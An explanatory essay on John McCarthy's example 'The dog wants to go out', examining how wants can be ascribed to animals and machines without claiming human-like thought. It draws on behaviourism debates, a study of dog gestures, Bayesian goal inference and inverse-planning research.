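# "The dog wants to go out": how we can ascribe wants without claiming a human-like thought process

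## The sentence "The dog wants to go out" and the argument built on it

In 1983, the computer scientist John McCarthy used the sentence "The dog wants to go out" as an example in an argument about mental language, the everyday vocabulary of wanting, believing, knowing and intending. McCarthy, who created the programming language Lisp and worked on artificial intelligence at Stanford University, held that a person who says this tells the listener something informative about the dog without claiming that it thinks as a human does. He argued that if people can speak of a dog's wants without making that claim, they can speak of some machines in the same way.

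The example comes from McCarthy's (1983) popular article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, in which he asks when people are right, or almost right, to describe vending machines and automatic bank tellers in words they ordinarily use for people. *John McCarthy's Home Page* lists the article as published in *Psychology Today* that year, and McCarthy's working drafts of 24 July and 5 August contain the passage about the dog.

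A statement that a being or system wants something is a want-ascription. Want-ascriptions are a kind of intentional attribution, which means describing a thing by states that are about something, such as beliefs, wants and intentions. "Intentional" in this technical sense has little to do with acting on purpose. A belief that the door is shut is intentional because it is about the door. The words that say what the dog wants, "to go out", are the content clause. The mechanism is the internal process, in nerves or circuits, that produces the behaviour. Much of the disagreement over sentences like McCarthy's is about how far a speaker describes a mechanism by supplying a content clause.

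### The passage and its claims

Suppose a family's dog scratches at the back door. Someone says, "The dog wants to go out," and the person nearest the door opens it. McCarthy gave only the sentence, without a scene, and drew several claims from it.

He began by separating wanting from one kind of thinking. Someone who says "The dog wants to go out" ascribes a want to the dog without claiming that it can form the thought "I want to go out" from its parts. Those parts would presumably be notions of oneself, of wanting and of going out, joined much as the words are in the English sentence. People can have that thought and can usually say it aloud, but the speaker doesn't need to ask whether the dog can do anything similar before opening the door.

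McCarthy then denied that the sentence is shorthand for something the dog did, for a specific prediction of what it will do next, or for a statement about its nervous system. (He gave reasons for rejecting the act and the nervous state, and none for rejecting the prediction.)

McCarthy offered no definition after these denials. He said the sentence is useful because of its connection with the dog's acts, likely behaviour and nervous system together, and also because its description of the dog "corresponds in an informative way with similar statements about people". A guest who has never kept a dog can act on the sentence because she has known people who wanted to go out. She will guess that opening the door will end the fuss and that a biscuit probably will not.

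McCarthy's last claim is that someone who says "The dog wants to go out" need not take a view on whether the dog can know what kind of animal it is, or even that it wants to go out. The second point matters more than it may seem to, because wanting something is different from knowing that one wants it. McCarthy had prepared for this distinction a few lines earlier, in a list of what human self-consciousness involves. One item was the ability to observe one's own mind and have beliefs and wants about it, as a smoker does who wishes he didn't want a cigarette. He wrote that observers cannot show that animals have more than a few of the abilities on the list, and he introduced the dog example almost immediately afterward.

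In a note on consciousness, McCarthy (1974) suggested that a simple form of it might involve beliefs about the world, and perhaps about oneself as an actor, but none about oneself as a thinker. He thought a dog could plausibly have this form. His 1983 argument does not depend on this opinion. It would hold equally well for a speaker who believed that dogs have a rich inner commentary, or for one who had never considered the matter.

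McCarthy's argument would hold even if ordinary speakers were less careful than he makes them out to be. Perhaps most people who say "The dog wants to go out" picture the dog thinking something like those words to itself, and many dog owners may well do so. But the argument is about what the sentence requires, not what the speaker imagines. A speaker can coherently say, "The dog wants to go out, though I have no idea whether it says anything to itself about it," but "The dog wants to go out, though nothing it does or would do has any bearing on going out" is hardly intelligible.

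McCarthy added the passage about the dog late in drafting the article. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, which he dated 1 April, McCarthy (1983) wrote that "Anthropomorphism is somewhat ok" and mentioned a different dog, one that looks for a thing in its usual place rather than where the dog left it. The dog that wants to go out is absent from his drafts of 7 May and 18 July. The passage first appears in his draft of 24 July, and he kept it word for word in the draft of 5 August.

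In the same week of July, McCarthy changed what he said about an automatic teller that refuses to pay out cash. On 18 July he had written that "It is not true" that the machine has the thought "There's no money in his account", though its designers built it to act as if it does. Six days later he wrote only that "we need not" ascribe the thought. He also cut the proverb about a thing that walks and quacks like a duck, which had been awkward beside the denial. He gave no reason for either change, but both fit the new passage. Denying that a machine or an animal has a certain thought requires knowing a good deal about its mechanism, while declining to ascribe the thought does not. In McCarthy's account, the person who talks about the dog only declines to ascribe the thought.

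### Starting from what people do with the sentence

Philosophers who appeal to ordinary language examine what people use a remark like this to do before asking what it must refer to. The order matters because someone who starts with reference will notice that "the dog" picks out the animal, conclude that "wants" must pick out something inside it, and look for that thing in the nerves or in a silent inner sentence. A philosopher who considers use first will notice that the speaker in the kitchen was getting the door opened, explaining the scratching to a guest, or telling a child not to scold the dog, and can then ask what has to be true of the dog for the remark to serve those purposes.

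McCarthy opened his article by quoting things people say about machines, such as that the vending machine wants another ten cents, or that the teller machine "doesn't yet know about the deposit I made this morning". He assumed that people who talk this way usually convey something, and he set out to find what it is.

Facts about usage can show what a speaker claims, but not whether the claim is true. The people in McCarthy's own May draft who explained lightning by the hammer of Thor or Zeus knew how to use sentences about angry gods, but that did not make the sentences true. Similarly, an appeal to ordinary language can show that someone who says "The dog wants to go out" is not asserting a theory of the canine mind, but finding out whether the dog does want to go out requires observing the dog.

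### Legitimate ascriptions and useful ones

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), a technical forerunner of the article, set two standards for applying mental words to machines. Under the first, ascribing beliefs, wants or abilities to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Under the second, it is useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, understand or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

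Ascribing a mental state to something can be useful even when the ascription doesn't convey what it would about a person. A parent who tells a toddler that the kettle is angry may keep the child away from the steam, and even teach the child something about what the kettle is about to do. But if the parent said that an aunt was angry, the child would learn that somebody had offended her and that an apology might help, and neither applies to the kettle. The reverse is also possible. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, but he conceded that thermostats alone would never have given anyone a reason to use the concept.

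McCarthy wrote these standards for machines, but they extend easily to animals. They depend on his argument that a speaker conveys information only by choosing among possibilities. The ascription has to distinguish the machine's present state from its past or future states, from the state it would have in other conditions, or from the states of other machines. "The dog wants to go out" distinguishes the dog at the door from the same dog an hour ago, back from its walk, and from the dog as it would be if its dinner were late. It also distinguishes the dog from the other one, asleep under the table.

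A critic would object to the word "same". If someone says that Grandmother wants to go out, the listener infers that she could say so herself and that she may have a particular place in mind. Neither inference follows from the remark about the dog. If every implication had to carry over, it would never be legitimate to ascribe wants to an animal. McCarthy's later wording is less strict, since a statement about a dog can correspond informatively with statements about people without matching them at every point. The dog example needs this looser standard, but neither wording specifies how much overlap is enough.

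Part of McCarthy's answer was to ascribe mental qualities separately from one another. He said he would not try to meet the objection that a system has no mental qualities at all "unless it also does X". He explained why more plainly in the May 1983 draft. If we first define a mind by most of the qualities of the human mind and then ask whether machines have one, he observed, the answer for the machines of the day is no. The inquiry then stops, and people lose the help that their intuitive psychology could have given them. He preferred to go "piecemeal" and ask when it is useful to ascribe each quality. We can then ascribe wants to a dog without deciding whether it has self-knowledge. He meant to be liberal in ascribing some qualities to simple systems, but conservative in his criteria for any particular quality.

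McCarthy added that such ascriptions are "perhaps never" logically required, even for humans. He defended them on practical grounds, even for a computer program whose complete listing is available. The listing and the program's surroundings determine everything it will do, so in principle its behavior can be worked out without ascribing beliefs to it. In practice, its state at a given moment usually can't be observed, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. Describing the program in terms of beliefs and goals may also yield general statements about it that no finite number of simulations would provide. McCarthy classed all his reasons as epistemological, meaning that they arise from the limits on what people can find out and work out.

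Most of the reasons for ascribing goals to a program apply more strongly to a dog, since nobody has a program listing for a dog. The exception is that ascribing goals to a program helps people find faults, because those goals are often close to what its designer had in mind, and a dog's wish to be in the garden has no designer's specification behind it. McCarthy noted that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely. A dog is in the second group, so ascribing wants to it is very useful but comparatively hard to make rigorous.

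### Good and bad anthropomorphism

People who object to talk like this usually accuse the speaker of anthropomorphism. McCarthy defined the word neutrally, as ascribing human characteristics to things that are not human, though people often use it to mean a mistake. He thought anthropomorphism was a good idea when it "says something that cannot as conveniently be said some other way".

By that measure, the remark about the dog does well. To avoid "wants", a speaker could say that the dog is in the condition in which it scratches at doors, whines, fetches its lead, or stares at whoever usually takes it out, and in which it stops doing these things once it is outside. This description is long and omits other signs that any owner would recognise, and the listener would probably translate it back into "wants to go out". The remark also may not count as anthropomorphism at all. McCarthy said that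 mental words arose from the human need to talk about other humans, but it does not follow that only humans want things. If dogs want things too, saying so does not attribute a peculiarly human characteristic to them.

McCarthy's example of the bad kind was a person who shouts "This terminal hates me!" and bashes the machine. He called this as silly as ever. He also declined to support giving personalities to cars and boats, and added that it is hard to tell whether anyone means it. He did not explain what is wrong with the remark about the terminal, but his criteria for other mental words suggest an answer. He wrote that "A likes B" means that A wants B's welfare, which requires A to have some concept of B's welfare. Hating someone would presumably require a concept of harm to that person. A terminal in 1983 had no such concept, and supposing that it hated its user did not help the user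 predict what it would do next or fix it.

In the discarded pages of the May draft, McCarthy gave a more serious case. When lightning struck a church, some people took it as a sign of God's displeasure with the congregation, and others as an attack by evil spirits of the air. Each explanation led to a technology of placating or exorcising, and its practitioners had to guess what the spirits knew, wanted and disliked. The technology failed because no spirits control the weather, yet McCarthy reckoned that lightning rods took a hundred years after Benjamin Franklin invented them to win out over prayer.

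This history shows that an ascription must be true of the thing it describes as well as convenient, since talk of angry spirits was convenient too. Near the end of the article, McCarthy warned against ascribing to a machine properties that the particular machine lacks, and remarked how easily people fool themselves "when there is something we want to believe".

Dog owners can make the same mistake. An owner might say that the dog wants to go out, then add that it is scratching the new paint to spite him. He is then ascribing much more to the dog, because a spiteful dog would need some notion of his annoyance. Scratching at the door is good evidence that the dog wants to go out, but almost no evidence of spite.

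## Why the sentence is not shorthand for behaviour, a prediction or a brain state

If "The dog wants to go out" were shorthand, some longer sentence that did not mention wants would have the same meaning and be true in exactly the same circumstances. Philosophers call such a translation a reduction. The longer sentence might describe what the dog has done, what it will do next, or the state of its brain. McCarthy rejected all of these in three sentences in 1983, but philosophers have argued about them at much greater length.

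### What the dog has done

McCarthy denied that "The dog wants to go out" is shorthand for something the dog did, because people can tell in many ways that a dog wants to go out. One dog scratches at the door, while another brings its lead or stands in the hall and stares. If the sentence meant that the dog had scratched at the door, it would be false of a dog that brought its lead instead. The sentence could mean that the dog had performed a particular act only if every dog that wanted to go out performed that act and no other dog did.

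Worsley and O'Hara (2018), in *Cross-species referential signalling events in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, studied how pet dogs ask for things. The owners of 37 dogs used their phones to film the animals at home whenever they seemed to be making a request. The four most common requests were for food or drink, a toy or bone, a scratch, and an opened door. The clips of these requests contained 242 bouts of communication. The researchers identified 19 gestures, counting only movements that a dog aimed at a person, that could not physically bring about the result, and that the dog kept up or varied until the person responded.

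Dogs used ten of these gestures when they seemed to want a door opened. The table shows how often the researchers recorded each of the ten for each kind of request.

| Gesture | Open the door | Food or drink | Scratch | Toy or bone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the head, usually between the person and an object | 110 | 195 | 20 | 56 |
| Touching briefly with one paw | 35 | 43 | 32 | 98 |
| Resting both front paws on something | 26 | 17 | 11 | 4 |
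| Jumping up and down | 17 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Pressing with the nose | 13 | 23 | 36 | 16 |
| Licking | 8 | 8 | 39 | 1 |
| Moving the head forward and up | 6 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Holding a paw in the air while sitting | 3 | 27 | 6 | 2 |
| Resting one front paw on something | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Standing on the hind legs | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Dogs also used each of the ten gestures for at least one other request, so none of them is enough to show that a dog wants a door opened. Dogs used eight of the other nine gestures for a single request, such as rolling over for a scratch, but they used no gesture only for doors. It is also hard to find a gesture that a dog must make if it wants to go out. Turning the head was the most common, but two of the 37 dogs did not do it in any of their clips.

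Even a more detailed description of the dog's behaviour doesn't give the meaning of "The dog wants to go out." Worsley and O'Hara found that in 96.1% of the head turns, the dog looked at the person, then at its apparent goal, then back at the person. But the sentence can't just mean that the dog has been looking back and forth between someone and the door, because a dog may do that when it hears a visitor on the step. Worsley and O'Hara also saw dogs make some gestures away from the goal, apparently to lead the person to it.

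Nor is the sentence short for a list of behaviours, such as scratching, staring or fetching the lead, because nobody has finished the list. The researchers recorded more kinds of gesture from dogs whose owners sent more clips, and they expected future studies to find new ones. Families can also add to the list. If they teach their dog to ring a bell by the back door, they gain a new way to tell that it wants to go out, but they still mean the same thing by the words. McCarthy argued similarly in 1979 that physicists who define length by a certain platinum bar will accept a better definition when someone proposes one, so the bar can't have been what they meant by "length".

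Although the gestures overlapped so much, people seldom disagreed about what a dog wanted. The researchers labelled each dog's goal and asked the owners to do the same. Not all of them did, but 97.6% of the researchers' labels matched the owners'. This is good evidence that people apply one description to many different behaviours.

Agreement between the owners' labels and the researchers' is weaker evidence that the description was right. Worsley and O'Hara inferred the goal partly from what ended the signalling. If someone opened the door and the dog stopped, they inferred that it had wanted the door open. An owner who had watched the same ending would naturally choose the same label. Some labels would also have matched by chance, because there were only a few common requests to choose from. "Open the door" is also broader than "wants to go out", since a dog may want a door opened so that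 it can come in.

### What the dog will do next

McCarthy gave no reason for rejecting the view that the sentence is a prediction, but cases that support him are easy to find. A dog may want to go out and yet stay on its blanket because it is raining hard and it hates getting wet, or because it has learned that the door is locked at this hour or that its owner shouts when it scratches. In each case, "The dog wants to go out" may well be true even though "The dog will go to the door" is false. A dog may also go to the door without wanting to go out, because someone has called it for its bath.

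The sentence is more plausibly a conditional prediction. The speaker may mean that the dog *would* go out if someone opened the door and *would* jump up if someone took down the lead. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. Dry sugar is soluble, for example, because it would dissolve if put in water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analytical behaviourists hold that the idea of a mental state is the idea of a behavioural disposition, or a family of them. On their view, people who ascribe a belief to someone are describing what that person might do in various situations, not that person's internal state.

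The classic source for this approach is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which distinguishes words for a tendency to do one sort of thing from words for a tendency to do many. "Cigarette-smoker" is the first kind of word and "grocer" is the second, because a grocer sells sugar, weighs tea and wraps butter, with no further activity of "grocing". Ryle thought that "know" and "believe" were like "grocer". Philosophers had looked for a single act of knowing or state of believing, failed to observe one, and decided it must be hidden inside the person. He compared this to concluding that solicitors must do their "solicitoring" behind locked doors, because all anyone sees them do is draft wills and defend clients.

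If wanting works in the same way, the dog that scratches, stares and fetches its lead is not also performing a private act of wanting. Ryle called statements about dispositions "inference-tickets", because they entitle people who accept them to infer one fact from another. If you know that John Doe knows French, and you hear that he has read a telegram in French, you can infer that he understood it. Similarly, someone who knows that the dog wants to go out can infer that it will jump up when someone takes down the lead, and can explain the scratch marks on the paint. Ryle allowed for short-term tickets as well as permanent ones, and this one lasts only until the dog has had its walk.

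Ryle did not treat mental words as shorthand for specific predictions. He pointed out that people still say a man knows French even if he fails to answer in French when asleep, drunk or in a panic. They expect only that he will ordinarily cope with most ordinary tasks in French, and "knows French" is no less useful for being vague. Ryle predicted that readers would call his book behaviourist, and he thought the label harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* calls this widespread view of his work a fundamental misapprehension.

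Ryle could treat the dog that stays in out of the rain as he treated the sleeping man, by saying that a dog that wants to go out will *ordinarily* go through an open door. But to translate the sentence into one about behaviour, he would have to say what counts as ordinary, which is hard to do without mentioning other wants and beliefs. The dog will go through the door unless it wants something else more, such as to stay dry, or believes that the door leads somewhere else.

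### The circle of wants and beliefs

Suppose a dog staying at a friend's house wants to go out but ignores the open garden door, because it has never seen anyone use the door and believes it leads to a larder. The dog's behaviour depends on where it believes the door leads as well as on what it wants. We can't define the belief by behaviour alone either, because a dog that believes the door leads outside would go through it only if it wanted to go out. A definition of either state in terms of behaviour therefore has to mention the other.

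In 1957 Peter Geach raised this objection to Ryle's account of belief. Ryle had described a gardener who expects rain and so leaves his watering-can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. Geach replied, in a passage that Place quotes in *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999), that Ryle had tacitly assumed that the gardener wanted the garden to do well. A resentful servant who hoped to ruin it might expect rain and do none of these things. Geach also gave the example of Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter and may have stood there bareheaded waiting for a threatened shower. Only someone who knew that he wished to do penance would have recognised this as the behaviour of a man expecting rain. Place noted that Geach did not make the corresponding point about wants, though many others have.

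In *Perceiving*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm made a different argument against behaviourism. He held that psychological states differ from merely physical ones because their objects need not exist. A horse can't eat its oats unless there are oats, but it can desire to be fed even if nobody is going to feed it. Chisholm argued that attempts to describe these "intentional" states in purely physical terms either fail or use another intentional term. He counted "ready for" and "behave appropriately to" as intentional terms, even though they seem to be about behaviour. Explaining the dog's want as a readiness to behave appropriately to going out therefore replaces one intentional phrase with another.

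Chisholm gives the example of a dog for which a bell is a sign of food. A behaviourist cannot say that the bell makes the dog expect food, because "expect" is one of the words he is trying to avoid. He could say instead that the bell affects the dog as food would, but then he has to say how similar the effects must be. If they must all be the same, the dog would have to start eating the bell. If only some must be the same, any stimulus would count as a sign of food, since all stimuli cause activity in the nerves.

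One behaviourist reply, from Place, compares wants and beliefs to the quantities in Ohm's law, I = V/R, where I is the current in a wire, V the voltage and R the resistance. Neither voltage nor resistance is mysterious just because we need both to work out the current. In the same way, a dog's behaviour may depend on two dispositions, a want and a belief, together. The comparison seems to me a fair answer to anyone who says that wants cannot be dispositions. But it does not make the sentence about the dog shorthand for a prediction, because knowing only what the dog wants, like knowing only the voltage, is not enough to predict the result.

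Another reply is to define wants and beliefs together. Schlosser notes in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, have a standard way to avoid the circularity, called a Ramsey sentence. They write down everything their theory implies about how wants and beliefs interact with each other and with behaviour, then replace mental words such as "wants" and "believes" with variables. A small part of the result might read: "There are states *X* and *Y* such that *X* tends to arise when the dog has been indoors for hours, *Y* tends to arise when it has seen people leave by this door, and a dog in both states tends to go to the door."

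Schlosser rejects behaviourism, but he argues that behaviourists can use the same device if they may refer to whatever in the animal causes its dispositions. This concedes a lot for anyone who hoped to talk only about behaviour, because *X* and *Y* are now states of the dog. The translation also now contains an entire theory of how dogs' wants and beliefs work, so it is no longer a prediction about one dog on one afternoon. Most owners could not write that theory down.

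McCarthy accepted that mental words depend on one another in this way. In 1983 he wrote that they "form a system that we fit as a whole to phenomena". He compared them to "electron" and "quark", which physicists understand through a theory and its predictions without defining each word separately. Children, he said, learn to ascribe wants and beliefs to other people without learning definitions. His principle of rationality, that a system does what it thinks will achieve its goals, combines thoughts and goals.

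McCarthy objected to behavioural definitions because one mental quality can keep another from showing. "I may think you are thick-headed," he wrote in 1979, "but politeness may prevent my saying so." A behaviourist could add that I would say so if I were less polite. McCarthy conceded that particular difficulties like this could be overcome, but thought that an impression of vagueness would remain. He also imagined a determined behaviourist trying to understand a computer by defining each of its qualities through its behaviour. He thought the behaviourist would make progress only by supposing that the machine had a memory, an arithmetic unit and other hidden parts, and then testing what followed.

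McCarthy said that he was partly trying to define mental qualities in terms of the states of a machine, which Ryle thought impossible and not worth trying. He believed that Ryle had implicitly demanded a rule for deciding, from a single state, whether a machine in that state believes a given sentence. McCarthy thought that no such rule could cover every machine. He proposed what he called a second-order definition, a set of criteria for judging whether a whole scheme of ascribed beliefs and goals is a good one. If he was right, saying that a dog wants to go out can depend on what is going on inside the dog without describing any particular thing inside it.

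### What is happening in the dog's brain

McCarthy argued that the sentence doesn't abbreviate a statement about the dog's nervous system, because people don't know enough about the physiology of dogs. A visitor who has never heard of a neuron can use the sentence correctly, so she can't be using it as shorthand for a description of neurons. Similarly, Dennett writes in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that someone can know everything worth knowing about bank balances and still have no idea how banks keep track of them.

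Something in the dog can still make the sentence true. Geach said that a physicist would lose patience with anyone who told him not to look for an actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, on the grounds that "magnetised" only tells us what the iron would do. He also made fun of Ryle's view by saying that, according to it, rubber's loss of elasticity has to do with the expiry of an inference-ticket and not with a change in the rubber. Similarly, when a dog comes in from its walk and no longer wants to go out, something about the dog has changed, and it would be surprising if nothing had changed in its brain.

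A stronger reason for doubting that the sentence describes a brain state is that different mechanisms might support the same want. Philosophers call this multiple realisability and associate it chiefly with Hilary Putnam. In McCarthy's version, engineers who can build an information-processing system from relays can also build it from neurons, gates or any other universal computing element. He ascribed beliefs about a room's temperature to thermostats, and noted that these beliefs vary less between thermostats than the devices that measure the temperature do. If an octopus can want to get out of its tank, it presumably does so with a nervous system very unlike a dog's.

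This argument does not rule out that wanting to go out is one kind of brain state in dogs and another in octopuses. All dogs have much the same kind of brain, so this is possible, and only research on dogs could settle it. But a speaker who says that the dog wants to go out uses the same verb she would use of her grandmother or the cat. If "wants" named a state found only in canine brains, a guest who knew people well but had never kept a dog would learn nothing from the remark.

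The best reply on behalf of brain states is that people can talk about a thing long before they know what it is. People who had never heard of hydrogen were asking for H2O when they asked for water. Perhaps dog owners have likewise been referring all along to a state of the dog's brain that neuroscientists will one day identify. Place made a similar comparison in 1954, when he wrote that the logical objections to calling consciousness a brain process are no greater than those to calling lightning "a motion of electric charges". But he made this claim only about conscious processes such as paying attention, and he largely kept Ryle's account of beliefs and motives as dispositions.

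The reply is right that people can refer to something without knowing what it is. But a word can refer to something without being an abbreviation for a description of it. When someone who knew no chemistry said "water", she was referring to H2O, but her word was not short for "H2O". So even if every dog's want turned out to be a brain state, McCarthy could still deny that "The dog wants to go out" is shorthand for a statement about the brain.

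"Wants" probably doesn't work like "water" either. Samples of water have a common composition, which chemists can use to correct ordinary speakers. If a clear liquid in a stream turned out not to be H2O, it wouldn't be water. Now imagine a dog that scratches at the door, runs into the garden when someone opens it, and settles down afterwards. A neuroscientist examines the dog and finds that its brain does all this in a way she has never seen in another dog. I think most people would say that the dog had wanted to go out and that it had an unusual brain. Someone who believes that wants are a particular kind of neural state would have to disagree, but he would need some other reason for his belief.

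Discoveries about the brain can still give people good reason to withdraw the sentence. If a vet found that a dog paws at doors only during mild seizures, and that it paws at walls in the same way, its owner would probably stop saying that it wants to go out. The seizures would matter because they explain the pawing and show that opening the door would not have stopped it. Experiments that separate wants from habits rely on similar reasoning, but do not require examining the dog's brain.

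## How a want combines with beliefs to tell us what to expect

A dog that wants to go out may trot to the back door, wake its owner, or lie down and wait. Which we should expect depends on what the dog believes about the doors and the people in the house. By McCarthy's principle of rationality, it will do what it thinks will achieve its goals. McCarthy added that the goals need no rational justification, so the principle applies even to a dog that wants to go out in a hailstorm. It also applies when the dog's beliefs are false.

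Suppose a house has a front door and a back door, and the dog always wants to go out. The table varies only the dog's beliefs.

| What the dog believes | What to expect |
|---|---|
| The front door is shut and the back door is open | It goes to the back door |
| Both doors are shut and its owner is awake in the kitchen | It goes to its owner, or scratches where she will hear it |
| Both doors are shut and its owner is asleep upstairs | It goes upstairs and whines, or waits by a door if whining has never woken her |
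| The back door is open, though someone has just shut it | It goes to the back door, finds it shut, and then looks for its owner |

Someone who knew the back door was shut but didn't consider what the dog believed would get the last case wrong. All four expectations also assume that the dog doesn't want something else more, such as to stay near its dinner.

Knowing what a dog wants helps us understand its behaviour even when we cannot predict exactly what it will do. McCarthy made this point about the word "tries". A machine may do something we had not thought of but can explain afterwards by its goal, and he held that we then have no choice but to say that it is trying to achieve that goal. Similarly, a dog shut in a conservatory may push at a loose panel that its owner had forgotten about. She could not have predicted the pushing, but she could have predicted that the dog would keep looking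 for a way out after finding one door closed, and when she hears the panel rattle she will know that the dog is trying to get out.

### Working back from the behaviour

People usually have to infer the want before they can predict anything from it. Imagine an owner who is considering just two explanations of her dog's behaviour, that it wants to go out and that it wants attention. All the numbers here are invented. She starts by thinking the explanations equally likely. The dog then goes to the door and looks back at her, which has a probability of 0.6 if it wants to go out and 0.1 if it wants attention. The odds are now 6 to 1 that it wants to go out. She pets the dog, and it carries on standing at the door and looking at her. Persisting like this has a probability of 0.8 if it wants to go out and 0.2 if it wants attention, so the odds rise by another factor of four:

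1 × (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 24

Odds of 24 to 1 are a probability of 24/25, or 96%.

She can now predict whether the dog will go through an open door by itself. If a dog that wants to go out has a 0.95 chance of doing so, and a dog that wants attention has a 0.3 chance, the probability that this dog will is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.3, or about 92%.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, for a dog with a given want, going to the door has no bearing on whether it persists after being petted, which may be false of a stubborn dog. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the dog came back from a long walk five minutes ago, the owner might start out thinking it ten times as likely to want attention as to want to go out, and the same evidence would leave her only 71% sure that it wanted to go out. She may also have missed an explanation. Suppose the dog might have heard a visitor on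 the step, in which case it would go to the door and look back with a probability of 0.5 and persist with a probability of 0.8. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the chance that it wants to go out falls from 96% to 53%.

These numbers depend on the dog's beliefs. Going to the door favours "wants to go out" by 6 to 1 only if the dog believes that the door leads outside and that the person can open it. A puppy that had never used the door might wander up to it just as often whichever of the two things it wanted, so the owner would learn nothing about what it wanted from seeing it there.

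### Inverse planning

An owner doesn't need statistics about dogs at doors to see that one of the probabilities should be higher than the other. She can work it out by asking what a dog with each want would have reason to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built a computational model of this reasoning and compared it with people's judgements. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and works back to the goal, which the researchers described as running the principle of rationality in reverse. They used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

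P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is how likely the goal was before anyone saw the actions, like the owner's starting odds. The middle term is how likely the actions are for someone with that goal, like her 0.6 and 0.1. The model calculates this term by assuming that every move carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal. The penalty is √2 for a diagonal step and 1 for standing still or stepping north, south, east or west. Routes with a lower total penalty are more probable, and a single parameter sets how reliably the agent picks the best move.

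In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with goals marked A, B and C. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien and could not pass through walls. The animation paused from time to time so that the participants could rate how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a solid wall, the participants at first thought it was about as likely to be heading for A as for B. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went around the wall, they thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have taken the short cut through the gap. An owner reasons the same way when her dog walks past an open back door and she begins to doubt that the dog wants to go out.

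The best-fitting version of the model assumed that an agent usually keeps its goal but occasionally changes it. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.82 for a version in which goals never changed. A simple rule that the agent probably wants whatever it has just moved towards did almost as well, at 0.96. Its predictions differed from the best model's mainly in a small number of trials in which the dot's latest moves were ambiguous but its earlier route was not. Much of the time, then, an owner could probably guess what her dog wants by looking at where it is heading. She needs the fuller reasoning, which also considers the dog's earlier route, when the dog is standing in the hall halfway between the door and the biscuit tin.

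These results are good evidence of how people ascribe goals, but not of whether the ascriptions are true. The dots had no goals, and the participants supposed they did because the researchers told them to. The experiments also covered only movement through small mazes, where the best route is easy to see.

A further limitation, which matters more for the dog, is that Baker and colleagues left beliefs out of the models they tested by assuming that each agent knew the whole maze. Without that assumption, an observer has to infer both wants and beliefs from a single path. A dog scratching at the larder door may want food, or it may want to go out and wrongly believe that the door leads outside. Baker and colleagues described how to extend the model to such cases, but said that the calculations would be so much harder that they would need approximations.

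Even babies seem to reason this way in the simpler case. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others on infants between six and twelve months old. Infants who knew any two of an agent's surroundings, action and goal could infer the third. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2016), children ascribe beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan their actions to get the most benefit for the least effort. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used an inferred goal to predict what an agent would do after its surroundings changed, as we do for the dog with the table of doors.

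Baker and colleagues did not settle whether people apply a theory of how rational agents behave or imagine themselves in the agent's position and notice what they would do. The difference could matter for a dog, because people who imagined themselves in the hall would imagine turning the handle, and they would have to remember that the dog can't.

### What the dog would have done

An owner can also use a want to say what would have happened in other circumstances. "If the dog had thought the back door was open," she says, "it would have gone there instead of waking me." Philosophers call a sentence like this a counterfactual, and it is hard to say what makes one true. Something else would have to have been different for the dog to believe the door was open. Perhaps someone would have opened it, and the dog would have smelled a fox and hidden under the table instead.

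McCarthy dealt with this problem by using an approximate theory, a partial description of a system within which a concept has a definite meaning that it may lack outside it. His example was a disagreement between two ski instructors. One says that a student would not have fallen if he had bent his knees in the turn. The other says he fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. McCarthy argued that they could agree because they shared a theory of skiing, and that their verdict might be quite rigorous within that theory. They didn't have to imagine a whole alternative world, as similar to ours as possible, in which the student shifted his weight.

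The theory of skiing treats bent knees and weight on the downhill ski as separate things, so the instructors can change one and leave the other alone. McCarthy illustrated the idea with a theory that describes part of the world by three quantities, *x*, *y* and *z*, which together determine a fourth, *u*. When all three are 1, *u* is 3, and when *x* is 2 and the others are 1, *u* is 5. If all three are in fact 1, then "if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true in the theory, because it means changing only *x*. Outside the theory, someone could object that if *x* were 2 then *y* would be 3, and *u* might not be 5.

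The fox example is an objection of this kind. In the everyday theory of dogs, the owner's sentence describes a case where the dog's want and its other beliefs stay the same and only its belief about the back door changes. The principle of rationality then gives a clear answer. That answer holds even if no change to the dog's brain could alter this belief alone, because the owner wasn't talking about its brain.

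McCarthy also sketched how an approximate theory relates to a more detailed one. The detailed theory might give the complete physical state of the dog, while the approximate theory lists a few of its wants and beliefs. Whenever the approximate theory applies, some state in it corresponds to the dog's physical state, and some quantities appear in both theories, such as where the dog is standing. But the approximate theory may also contain quantities that match nothing in the detailed one, perhaps including how much more the dog wants to go out than to stay dry. McCarthy thought that even if someone constructed a physical quantity to match, its definition would often seem arbitrary, because people had only used the concept within the approximate theory. He said this is why a useful concept may "seem to vanish if examined too closely".

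The theory doesn't apply to the dog in every condition. During a seizure, for example, the dog's movements no longer depend on what it wants.

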